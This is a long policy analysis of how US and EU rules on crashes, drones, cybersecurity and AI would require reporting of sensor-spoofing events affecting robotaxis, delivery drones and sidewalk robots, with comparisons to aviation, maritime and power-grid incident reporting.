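- Five calendar days, if the crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, leads to a tow-away, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
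- The 15th of the following month, for other crashes with property damage. If the expected damage is $1,000 or less, the company reports only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. If notice arrives on a Friday, the five-day report is due the following Wednesday, because weekends count. An operator therefore cannot wait until it knows whether a signal was false. It can mention the suspicion in the report's free-text narrative. If it later learns something materially new, it has to update a five-day report by the 15th of the next month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

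The robotaxi in the example did not hit anything, but its passenger is in hospital. The passenger is not "another road user" in any ordinary sense, and the order's definition of a vulnerable road user excludes people inside cars. On the most natural reading of the order, the company does not have to report the incident.

Small changes to the event can change whether the company must report it. If a following car runs into the robotaxi, the event is a crash, and the company must report it within five days because the passenger was taken to hospital. The same deadline applies if the following car swerves into a lamp post and someone alleges that the sudden braking contributed. If the following car only dents the robotaxi's bumper, causing less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, the company does not have to report at all.

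NHTSA publishes the reports and updates them monthly. Companies can request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA also relies on complaints and news reports, and manufacturers must separately report safety-related defects. A vulnerability to spoofing might be such a defect, but the order does not specify whether it is.

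NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information the order requires, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. The previous approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years, so NHTSA applied in May 2026 to reinstate it. NHTSA is keeping the order in its current form, and a company should confirm the approval's status before assuming that a gap allows it to stop reporting.

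### Drones under present and proposed American rules

Small drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules unless they have another authorisation. eCFR's *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting* requires the pilot in command to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone within ten calendar days. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, separately requires immediate notice if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage.

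Many delivery companies fly under exemptions or certificates whose conditions may require more reporting. The *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, describes a form for reporting drones that leave their planned path, cross a virtual boundary or land outside the designated area. The form also covers security breaches. The garden landing fits the form. The operator's authorisation determines whether it has to file the form, so its staff should check that first.

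A new FAA rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine, but it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had already missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

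The proposal would require far more reports than Part 107 does. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and more than $500 of property damage. The operator would have to report the garden landing, whatever its cause, because it was unplanned.

*Hacker No Fly Zone*, a law firm's analysis of the proposed Part 108 (Ferraro, 2025), explains that operators would have 96 hours to report a cybersecurity incident that causes loss of control, or any unauthorised access to their facilities, aircraft, networks or data. The 96 hours run from the event, not from its discovery, so if an analyst finds signs of spoofing in the raw signals on the fifth day, the deadline has already passed. Operators would therefore need to begin their checks on the day of every unexplained landing and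 send an incomplete first report.

Manufacturers would have ten calendar days to report an "identified hazard" in one of their models. The proposal does not define "hazard", but Ferraro thinks the FAA could reasonably interpret it to include cybersecurity incidents. The ordinary meaning of the word would also cover a receiver that accepts false satellite signals.

### Permits for sidewalk robots

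Sidewalk robots in the United States operate mainly under state laws and city permits, so reporting duties vary by location. Chicago approved its pilot programme in September 2022 under a permit for new kinds of business, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022). The city's licensing department told CBS News that the permit requires companies to report injuries related to their robots.

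The robot that wandered onto the next street injured nobody, so this term would not apply to it. Two robots broke bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026, but it is unclear whether the permit required operators to report property damage alone. An operator in Chicago should ask the department for the full terms, including the reporting deadline and whether the city publishes the reports.

Government Technology reports that Chicago's delivery robot pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) quotes the mayor describing the pilot as a way to find out what works and what needs improvement. The council would learn little about robots that lose their way from injury reports alone.

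### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts. Most of its requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, these duties fall on manufacturers and, to the extent that they help develop a product, on organisations that maintain open-source software. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is too broad in stating that "all entities" must now report. A courier that buys its robots has no duty under this law, though it may hold the only evidence of an attack. The purchase contract should state how quickly the courier must pass that evidence to the manufacturer.

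Two events trigger the duty to report. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a weakness in the product that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used. The second is a severe incident, meaning one that harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could lead to malicious code running, even if nobody is hurt.

The manufacturer sends a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the 72-hour notice for an incident. The European Commission expects manufacturers to update their notices as their investigations advance, according to guidance quoted by TechTarget, so an early report may be incomplete.

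The reports go to ENISA and a national response team, not to a public database. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so operators can learn about attacks on other fleets that use the same robot.

The law firm briefing *Cyber Resilience Act*, from McCann FitzGerald, describes the Act as covering products on the EU market that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network. A delivery robot with a mobile connection fits this description. The Act excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law and products certified under its aviation law. Many drones fly without such a certificate, so the Act can cover them.

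The Act applies to products supplied for use on the EU market, so it may not cover a company that builds robots and operates them itself, without ever selling, renting or lending them to anyone else. If that reading is right, the makers of two identical robots could have different duties depending on who owns the robots. A company should get legal advice before relying on this reading. The maker of a lidar or receiver inside the robot may also have its own duty.

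### Couriers, cars and the AI Act

NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important services, places the reporting duty on the operator. It covers postal and courier services, generally those with at least 50 staff or with annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Details vary by country because national laws put the directive into effect. A company has to report a significant incident within 24 hours, follow up within 72 hours and send a final report a month later. It may also have to inform customers, and the authorities can inform the public if necessary.

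An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. A false signal that stopped 200 robots across a city for an afternoon might qualify, but one robot on the wrong street normally would not. It is also unclear whether a company that delivers hot meals counts as a courier, because the directive takes its definition from postal law, which concerns addressed items and packages. For robotaxis, the closest category is operators of "intelligent transport systems", and it is equally unclear whether that includes a taxi company.

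UN Regulation 155 governs the cybersecurity of cars in the EU and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found, including relevant information on new cyberattacks, and confirm that its protections still work. The report goes to the authority that approved the vehicle or to that authority's technical service, and the regulation does not require publication. The ghost object belongs in the report if the manufacturer recognises it as an attack, but the manufacturer could wait up to a year to report it, which is a long time to leave other manufacturers with the same lidar uninformed. Europe's approval rules for fully automated vehicles separately require manufacturers to report safety-critical events, and the passenger's injury is more likely to be reported under those rules.

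The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property. They normally have 15 days to report, or ten days for a death. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for others. Since the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, it seems that no provider will have to report under it before then.

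Even later, the Act will leave approved cars and certified aircraft mostly to the laws for those sectors. A sidewalk robot is a machine, so its legal position depends on how the amended Act treats AI that performs a safety function in machinery. The robot's arrival on the wrong street would not be a serious incident in any case, because it harmed nobody.

### The three events under each set of rules

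In the table, "yes" and "no" follow from the wording of the rule. "Arguable" and "probably" mark answers that depend on interpretation. Each column shows what the answer would be if the event had happened where that rule applies.

| Rule and first deadline | Robot on the wrong street | Robotaxi passenger hurt, no impact | Drone in a garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order: 5 days or monthly | No | Probably no; yes if the braking contributes to a serious crash | No |
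| Part 107: 10 days | No | No | No, as damage is below $500 |
| Proposed Part 108: 96 hours for security events | No | No | Yes, as an unplanned landing; arguable as a security event |
| Chicago permit: deadline in the permit | Probably no | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act: 24 hours | Arguable | No, for an approved car | Arguable; no if certified |
| NIS2: 24 hours | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
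| UN Regulation 155: at least yearly | No | Yes, if the manufacturer recognises an attack | No |
| AI Act: 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | No | Probably no | No |

Under the rules in force, only the robotaxi event creates a fairly clear duty to report an attack, and that report may be a year away. The other possible duties depend on whether a false signal counts as a cyber incident. State rules, individual authorisations and Europe's system for reporting aviation occurrences can add further duties.

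### Does a false signal count as a cyber incident?

Many people would say that a cyber incident needs an intruder. The wording of the laws differs on this.

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to addressing sensor spoofing directly. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages, classed as spoofed data that a vehicle receives, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude satellite-navigation spoofing from its monitoring on the grounds that nobody entered the vehicle's network. The list less clearly covers a laser aimed at a lidar, because the entry on sensors appears among threats to the vehicle's connections, although the word "sensors" supports including it.

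NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act both define an "incident" as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on computer systems. The definition does not include unauthorised access as a condition, so an event can be an incident even without an intruder. The EU's term for a computer system is also broad enough to include a robot.

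The disagreement is about "authenticity" and "integrity". An operator could argue that a spoofed lidar's data were authentic, because the sensor accurately recorded the light that reached it and nobody altered the result. But the software uses those data as measurements of real surfaces, and the attacker made them false. Treating the data as compromised fits the law's purpose better, since falsifying a distance does the same harm before or after the sensor digitises it. This reading works less well for an altered object such as a doctored stop sign, because the camera's data are accurate and calling them compromised would stretch the definition.

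It is not always clear whether a spoofing attack exploits a vulnerability that must be reported. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product. A lidar seems to have one if its predictable firing pattern lets an attacker add false objects. But a receiver that accepts unsigned GPS signals is working as the satellite system's design requires, so its maker could argue that the weakness is in GPS. That argument gets weaker as authenticated signals and better checks become available, because the maker can then choose to use them.

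The evidence has to be reliable as well. Of the three grades for spoofing events, "confirmed" would meet this standard, "probable" arguably would, and "suspected" would not. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware, so the manufacturer should record when and why it moved an event to a higher grade.

The proposed Part 108 is the least clear about whether spoofing must be reported. Two of its three security triggers require unauthorised access, which a false signal does not involve. The third is a cybersecurity incident that causes loss of control, which the FAA also describes as a "security breach". A drone that follows false positions is arguably out of its operator's control, but it is unclear whether spoofing it counts as a security breach.

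A related term in the proposal does little to clarify whether spoofing is covered. Manufacturers would have to protect drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", which, according to Ferraro, include the effects of external systems but exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. One could infer that spoofing is included, because the exclusion names only jamming, or that it is excluded too, because both are radio interference. The FAA's fact sheet, however, describes the same duty as protection from "intentional electronic interference", which in everyday language would include jamming. The final rule's definitions should take precedence over either summary. CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, has its own definitions.

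An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by reporting what the machine did and describing the false signal as a possible cause. Under the proposal's rule on unplanned landings, for example, the operator would report the garden landing to the FAA without having to decide what "cyber" means.

### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss here is an event in which a false reading changes how a robot moves but causes no injury or damage. Two of the three invented events nearly fit this definition, and no current rule clearly requires a report on either.

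The strongest reason to collect reports of harmless attacks is that harm is a poor measure of how often attacks occur. If one spoofing attack in 50 hurts someone, a rule that covers only injuries will miss the other 49. Reports of those attacks would also show which kinds are becoming more common while they are still mostly harmless.

Near-miss reports could also reveal attacks that no single company can recognise. If two robots from different companies raise an alarm in the same minute, each company sees only its own unexplained alarm and will probably attribute it to nearby buildings. A shared register could match the two alarms. It would also make the lack of documented attacks on delivery robots more informative, because nobody currently has to record them.

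The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting essential to oversight when it commented on the renewal of the crash order (*CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). In May 2026, NHTSA decided not to expand that order to cover near misses or successful automated interventions without an impact, because this would increase the burden on industry.

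### Cost, false alarms and exposure

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of work, shared among engineers, managers and a lawyer. It expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and a total burden of 19,208 hours. A near-miss rule that covered every alarm would take far more time. The example fleet of 1,000 robots produced about 360 false alarms a day. At two hours each, reporting them would take 720 hours a day, or the full-time work of 90 people. Over a year, this one fleet would need almost 14 times as many hours for reporting as NHTSA expects for the whole industry.

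The objection rules out requiring a report for every alarm, but not a narrower rule. If automatic checks explain 99 alarms out of 100, three or four a day would remain unexplained, and reporting them would take about seven hours. Short electronic entries would take less time.

False alarms are a problem for the regulator too. In the same example, only about one alarm in 10,700 was a real attack, so real attacks could be hard to find in a database of unchecked reports. Operators therefore need to do some checking before they report a near miss. For its crash order, NHTSA rejected calls for extra verification because of the delay, as it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. That makes sense for a collision, but a suspected near miss from spoofing may be a false alarm. A monthly deadline would suit most of these events better than a five-day one, with faster notice if several robots are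 affected at once.

The most difficult objection to public reports is that they could help attackers choose targets, for example by revealing that a certain lidar accepted false pulses at a certain junction. Under the crash order, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold such details from the narrative, but it must bracket the exact words and support a claim that they are confidential business information. That category protects commercial secrets, and a description of an attack may not qualify.

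Withholding details also has drawbacks. Hill and Parkinson (2026) question, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records. NHTSA says that federal law stops it from giving confidential material even to state governments, so a state that licenses robotaxis may be unable to read the part of a report that explains the crash. Under the European approach, operators report confidentially to authorities and affected users receive warnings. This protects the details better but gives outsiders no way to check whether anyone acts on the reports. A near-miss register could publish monthly counts by sensor type and region, and share the model, place and method only with regulators and operators that use the same equipment.

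Companies may also fear that honest reporting will make them look dangerous, because an operator with good detectors will find more attacks than one that does not look. NHTSA warns that its crash data cannot be used to compare companies fairly, partly because the reports do not include total mileage. A near-miss register would need to record robot operating hours alongside each count, and even then the counts would partly reflect how hard each company had searched.

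A workable rule might cover only events that reach the grade of "probable" and in which the robot changed its movement. However, a company could avoid reporting by deleting its raw sensor data, because its events could then never reach that grade. The rule would therefore also need to set a minimum period for keeping the data and require a monthly count of unexplained events. With those additions, the case for mandatory reporting seems stronger than the objections, at least for large fleets. For an operator with ten robots, the fixed cost of the software and storage may outweigh the value of a few more reports.

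Regulators will have opportunities to try this. NHTSA plans to turn its order into a permanent regulation, and a proposal may invite comments on what companies should have to report. The regulation would still not cover sidewalk robots, so states and cities would decide what their operators must report. Chicago could add near-miss reporting to its permit terms if it extends the pilot beyond May 2027.

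## How aviation, shipping and electricity handle such reports

Airlines already report many cases of false or lost satellite positions in which nobody is harmed, but robot operators rarely have to report such cases. Ships have a simpler, voluntary reporting system, and American power companies must report a serious cyber incident within one hour.

### From the cockpit to a public warning

If an airliner's map display jumps several miles sideways during descent, the pilots tell air traffic control by radio. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU aviation regulator EASA, recommends standard phrases for this call. The controller can then guide the aircraft by radar, which measures its position independently, and warn other pilots nearby.

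In the United States, the controller also files a report. The FAA gave controllers a separate category for GPS problems only in June 2026, with one subtype for known tests and another for unexplained interference. Before that, they filed most such events under "Emergency" or "Public Inquiry". FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Occurrence Reporting* (2026), the order that made the change, acknowledges that monitoring staff were likely to miss reports filed this way.

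The FAA also wants pilots to file a written report after landing, according to Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. The form on the FAA's *Report a GPS Anomaly* page has fields for where the effects began and ended, the receiver's model and software version, the satellites in view and any clock error. A robot could fill in nearly all of these fields from its log.

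In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives crew members 72 hours to report an event that may pose a significant safety risk. The airline then has another 72 hours to pass the report to its national authority. EASA also expects airlines to report suspected spoofing to the aircraft's manufacturer, since the same equipment may react badly on other aircraft.

Pilots learn of known interference from official notices they check before a flight. The FAA publishes a notice once it has corroborated the interference, according to its 2024 slides *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*. This can be too slow to help. In the FAA meeting record *GPS Interference*, a speaker explains that the event is often over by the time anyone has verified it.

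Europe has no common practice either. An exercise in March 2025 showed that air traffic organisations respond to interference in very different ways, according to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates Europe's air traffic. EUROCONTROL and EASA plan to agree on criteria for deciding when interference has started and ended, and when to issue and cancel a notice.

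Some reports get a quick answer. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for GPS backups, describes in *FAA* (2025) how it reported interference on a Saturday after its staff had been on an affected aircraft. The FAA replied on Sunday that an announced military exercise was the likely cause. This is a single case, and the foundation is well known to the authorities. IATA, the airlines' trade association, worked with the air traffic service at Mexico City's main airport to find and mitigate the cause of satellite signal losses on the approach.

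Most GPS interference in the United States seems to have an innocent explanation. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) describes malicious jamming and spoofing as rare in the continental United States, but encourages pilots to report interference because reports help authorities find the source.

### Which events deserve a report

EASA's guidance lets airlines keep harmless jamming events in their own records instead of reporting them, because these reports were taking airlines and authorities a lot of time and contained nothing new. It recommends reporting every spoofing event, because these still reveal new effects on particular types of aircraft. For example, a false position can set off a false ground-collision alarm, and the pilots may respond with a steep climb that the controller does not expect.

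Pilots should report spoofing by radio only if it is unexpected, if it may affect safety or if they need help. This keeps the radio free for urgent calls, while written reports preserve the record.

Robot operators could divide their reports the same way. Robots often lose satellite signals among tall buildings, so a monthly total would be enough for those events, but operators would report each probable case of spoofing separately.

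The weak point in this reporting is that crews may be unable to tell jamming from spoofing. According to EASA, no cockpit alert distinguishes the two, and some of their effects look alike. A crew might therefore mistake spoofing for harmless jamming and not report it.

### What the interference figures measure

IATA (2026) found that airlines' reports of GPS spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67%. But the number of reports depends on people as well as on interference:

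reports = events × share that crews notice × share of those that they report

Reports of spoofing almost tripled, but attacks may have risen less if crews became better at noticing and reporting them, for instance because of training. If crews reported 30% of cases in 2023 and 60% in 2025, attacks would have risen by less than half. These percentages are invented, and the true ones seem to be unknown. Jamming reports may have the opposite bias, because the count falls when airlines stop reporting harmless cases, even if the interference continues.

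Aircraft recorders capture GPS losses whether or not anyone reports them. IATA also collects this data. Based on it, GPS losses rose from an estimated 31 per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025, according to *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025), an article in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada. Airlines' reports give a far lower rate of 0.77 events per 1,000 flights, based on 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025).

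Even the 2022 figure for recorded losses is 40 times the reported rate. The comparison is rough because the periods, and possibly the airlines, differ, and a recorded loss can have an innocent cause. Still, a gap this large suggests that most losses never lead to a report.

Other sources count affected flights. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, cites a report by six European countries that put the number at almost 123,000. Reports, recorded losses and affected flights are different units, so comparing one with another can't show whether interference is growing.

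EASA also monitors interference through the positions that aircraft broadcast. Each broadcast includes a quality rating from 0 (the position could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (it is accurate to within 7.5 metres). EASA calculates the share of aircraft with poor ratings in each region, counting only those that had a good signal for long enough earlier in the flight, which helps to exclude faulty receivers. It also looks for pairs of positions that would require an impossible speed, a possible sign of spoofing. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 43 regions affected in the previous week and marked six for spoofing.

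This method probably works better for jamming than for careful spoofing. A receiver that accepts false signals may still give its position a good rating, and a false position that drifts slowly never implies an impossible speed. A robot fleet that relied on similar data would have the same weakness.

The mix of airlines that contribute can also skew the data, because an airline that reports diligently makes its usual airports look worse. IATA scores its data for bias by country, region, contributor and airport. A shared register for robots would need a similar check.

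### Protecting people who report

A pilot who follows a false position may enter the wrong airspace and break a rule. If pilots could lose their licences for reporting this, many would not report it.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. NASA is not the regulator and cannot punish anyone. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish many of the reports in a searchable database. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the regulator, the FAA, generally does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

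EU law protects people who report through the ordinary system. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Authorities may use the reports only to improve safety.

### Ships and the Coast Guard's public log

The US Coast Guard Navigation Center is the contact point for civilian GPS users outside aviation, according to the federal web page *GPS Service Outages & Status Reports*. An American operator of robotaxis or sidewalk robots can report a false position through the same channel as a ship, but is not required to. The center sends aviation users, who would include drone operators, to the FAA.

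The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center publishes reports of GPS problems, with its own findings, in its *GPS User Issue Detection & Evaluation (GUIDE) Tool*. On 30 September 2025, the tanker NCC Huda reported spoofing in the Arabian Gulf. The center found no fault in the satellites, no authorised GPS tests in the area and no matching reports from other agencies, and considered space weather an unlikely cause. Its conclusion was "Unknown Interference".

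A fleet operator would make similar checks on its own alarms but would find it harder to learn what other agencies had received. These checks rule out some ordinary causes but do not identify a transmitter. The public log can still help other users find patterns. For example, the next entry is from a ship that had a GPS problem when leaving Bahrain the same day.

The log also names the ship. A robot company might be reluctant to report if the public could see its name next to every suspected attack.

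The Navigation Center e-mails GPS status messages to subscribers and lists planned tests. The US Maritime Administration publishes advisories that name waters where ships have lost their satellite positions or received false ones. Like the notices for pilots, these warnings work best for interference that lasts for days or recurs in the same place.

### When people blame interference for an accident

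In June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz, where many ships were experiencing GPS interference. Press reports suggested a connection and noted that Front Eagle's tracking data had placed it on land in Iran two days earlier. But the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said that initial information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

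The two explanations are compatible, because a false position could have contributed to a misjudgement. But a false position two days earlier does not show what the crew saw just before the collision. Investigators need the ship's own recordings to establish that.

Official confirmation of interference does not establish the cause of a crash either. *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*, an article by the pilot-training company FlightSafety, describes a fatal crash near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report confirms that the American military was jamming GPS around the area at the time, but does not establish how far, if at all, the jamming contributed to the crash.

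A report on a robot accident should therefore record separately whether there was interference, whether the robot used false data from it, and whether those data changed the robot's movement. Otherwise, a database could count every accident near a transmitter as caused by spoofing.

### The electricity industry's one-hour deadline

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets security standards for the high-voltage grid. Its incident-reporting standard, CIP-008-6, requires companies to report an incident within one hour if it compromised or disrupted an important control system or the electronic barriers around it, and to report an attempted compromise by the end of the next day. These deadlines apply to systems that could seriously affect the grid, such as those in major control centres and some power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts.

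NERC included attempts because the previous standard had produced almost no information. It led to no reports of cyber incidents for 2016, although a federal response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector that year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the energy sector also includes oil and gas, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded the threshold was too high and ordered the change. A threshold based on harm also produces too few reports for robots.

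Sensor spoofing matters to power companies because many substations set their clocks by GPS. The voltage on the American grid goes through 60 cycles a second, and the companies compare its phase (its position within the cycle) at different places. A clock error of Δ*t* seconds shifts the measured phase by

phase error = 360° × 60 × Δ*t*

An error of one millisecond therefore produces a phase error of 21.6 degrees. Software that compares the two ends of a power line could calculate a power flow that does not exist, even though both instruments measured the voltage correctly.

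It is less clear whether a company has to report a false time signal. NERC's definition of an incident includes malicious acts that disrupt, or try to disrupt, a protected control system. A false signal that stops such a system from working properly seems to qualify. If a backup clock prevents any effect, the event is at most an attempt, and each company sets its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. A false measurement is harder still to classify if the control system keeps running normally.

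The hour also starts only when the company determines that the incident is reportable, so it can spend three days investigating a strange phase reading without missing the deadline. This gives companies time to rule out ordinary faults, but it gives them a reason to delay the decision.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, favours reporting GPS interference even when users have carried on with a backup source of time, such as an atomic clock. Its *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2023) explains that timely reports still help to attribute the interference.

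### CIRCIA, the pending cross-sector law

An American power company may have to report a single cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will create a common duty to report to CISA but may not replace the other requirements. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

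The duty to report cyber incidents to CISA was not yet in force in early December 2026. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. It held public meetings in June 2026, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, treat as possible clues to the final text. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA does not seem to have published it since.

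The proposal would apply to an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Transport is one of these sectors, so a large robotaxi or delivery company might be covered. The final rule could leave such companies out, because the number of organisations covered was a common objection. The final text is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so nobody outside government can tell how much CISA has changed. Companies will also have to check whether the final definition of an incident includes a false physical signal.

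For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Mascellino reports that other organisations can report voluntarily and may qualify for protection from public disclosure. CISA's new form, launched on 9 November 2026, has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. A laser pulse aimed at a lidar fits none of these categories well, so an operator would have to describe it in words. Analysts might then overlook it, just as the FAA overlooked GPS problems filed as emergencies.

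### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What triggers a report | First deadline | Confidentiality and protection from blame | Feedback to others | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Significant safety risk; EASA recommends reporting all spoofing | 72 hours | Restricted access; protects honest mistakes | Authorities share a database | National penalties |
| NASA | Any aviation safety concern | None; 10 days for protection from penalties | NASA removes names; limited protection from FAA penalties | Public database and safety alerts | None; voluntary |
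| US Coast Guard | Any GPS problem outside aviation | None | Public log, which can name the ship | Public findings and advisories | None; voluntary |
| NERC | Compromise or disruption of an important control system, or an attempt | One hour; next day for an attempt | Reports go to an information-sharing centre that NERC separates from its enforcement staff | Alerts to other power companies | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day per violation |
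| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on use by regulators | Anonymised summaries | Subpoenas and court action |

The schemes with the shortest deadlines do not necessarily produce the most useful information. NASA cannot compel reports, but people have a strong personal reason to send them. NERC can impose heavy fines, but the old standard produced no reports for 2016 because it did not cover events below its threshold.

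### What would work for robot fleets

A separate category for suspected spoofing is the easiest feature to copy. A city could add one to its permit forms, and a fleet operator to its internal fault records. Without it, staff may file a false lidar reading under "sensor fault" and a false position under "navigation error", and nobody will connect the two.

Automatic reporting may suit robots better than aircraft. European aviation authorities are still investigating whether they can use logs that airlines download after a flight, and standards groups are working on a way for receivers to broadcast that they are being interfered with. Many delivery robots already have a mobile connection and could send a short record within minutes. Regulators would then depend less on people's willingness to report, but they would still depend on each company's detectors and on the company setting them honestly.

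Aviation reports also benefit from trained crews. A pilot can compare the map with the view outside, decide whether the event matters and describe what happened. A robot produces only an alarm, which is usually false, so its operator has to do the triage a pilot would do.

Live warnings are harder to copy, because city streets have no equivalent of an air traffic controller. A shared service could warn every company in a district once two fleets had independently reported the same problem. Requiring two reports would slow the warning slightly, but it would prevent one company's faulty detector from triggering a false warning to everyone. Like a robot's own GNSS alarm, the warning should make robots rely less on GNSS rather than make them stop moving.

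Confidentiality works best with many participants. IATA represents more than 370 airlines, so a report with the airline's name removed could come from any of them. If only two companies operate sidewalk robots in a city, removing the name hides little, and details such as the type of lidar may identify the company. A national pool that publishes results by region would protect companies better than a city register.

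Protection from punishment should cover individuals more than companies. A remote operator who steers a robot into a wall after trusting a false map position should be able to report it without losing their job. A company that knows its receivers accept false signals and does nothing should have less protection, because immunity would remove one of its reasons to fix them.

NERC's one-hour deadline relies on control rooms staffed day and night, a limited number of large companies, and a regulator that can impose heavy fines. These conditions don't hold for businesses with ten robots. For most suspected spoofing, a monthly deadline like the one for other near misses would be more realistic, with notice within 72 hours if several robots are affected. The rule should also limit how long an operator can leave an event ungraded, so that the operator cannot postpone the deadline indefinitely.

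Even strong regulators do not guarantee good feedback. IATA found that countries had completed reports, as international rules require, for only 63% of accidents between 2019 and 2023, with regional rates from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States. City departments that license sidewalk robots usually have far less technical expertise than an aviation authority. In the United States, the Coast Guard's Navigation Center could analyse their reports of GPS problems, since it already accepts such reports from any civilian user on the ground. It does not do this for lidar, cameras or radar, so another organisation would have to handle reports of attacks on those sensors.

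## Disclosing a weakness before it is exploited

Disclosing a weakness means telling someone that an attacker could deceive a product, even if no one has done so outside a laboratory. An event report describes something that happened to a particular robot. A researcher who hides a pedestrian from a lidar on a private road has no incident to report, but every fleet that uses the lidar needs to know the result. The researcher would normally tell the maker first, because the maker can change the product. If an attacker then uses the weakness, event reporting applies too, and the EU's 24-hour deadline for manufacturers may start.

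### From private notice to public advisory

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it by reproducing it and prepares a fix. The two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away for software, so that the maker can't delay indefinitely. They then publish an advisory that lists the affected products and what customers should do. A government agency may relay messages between them, especially if the flaw affects several makers' products.

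Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a blog on industrial security, describes a typical software case. Karn Ganeshen reported three flaws in web servers made by Carlo Gavazzi, the company wrote new firmware, and Ganeshen checked that it worked. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published an advisory with a catalogue number for each flaw. Customers only had to install the update.

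### The 2017 accelerometer alert

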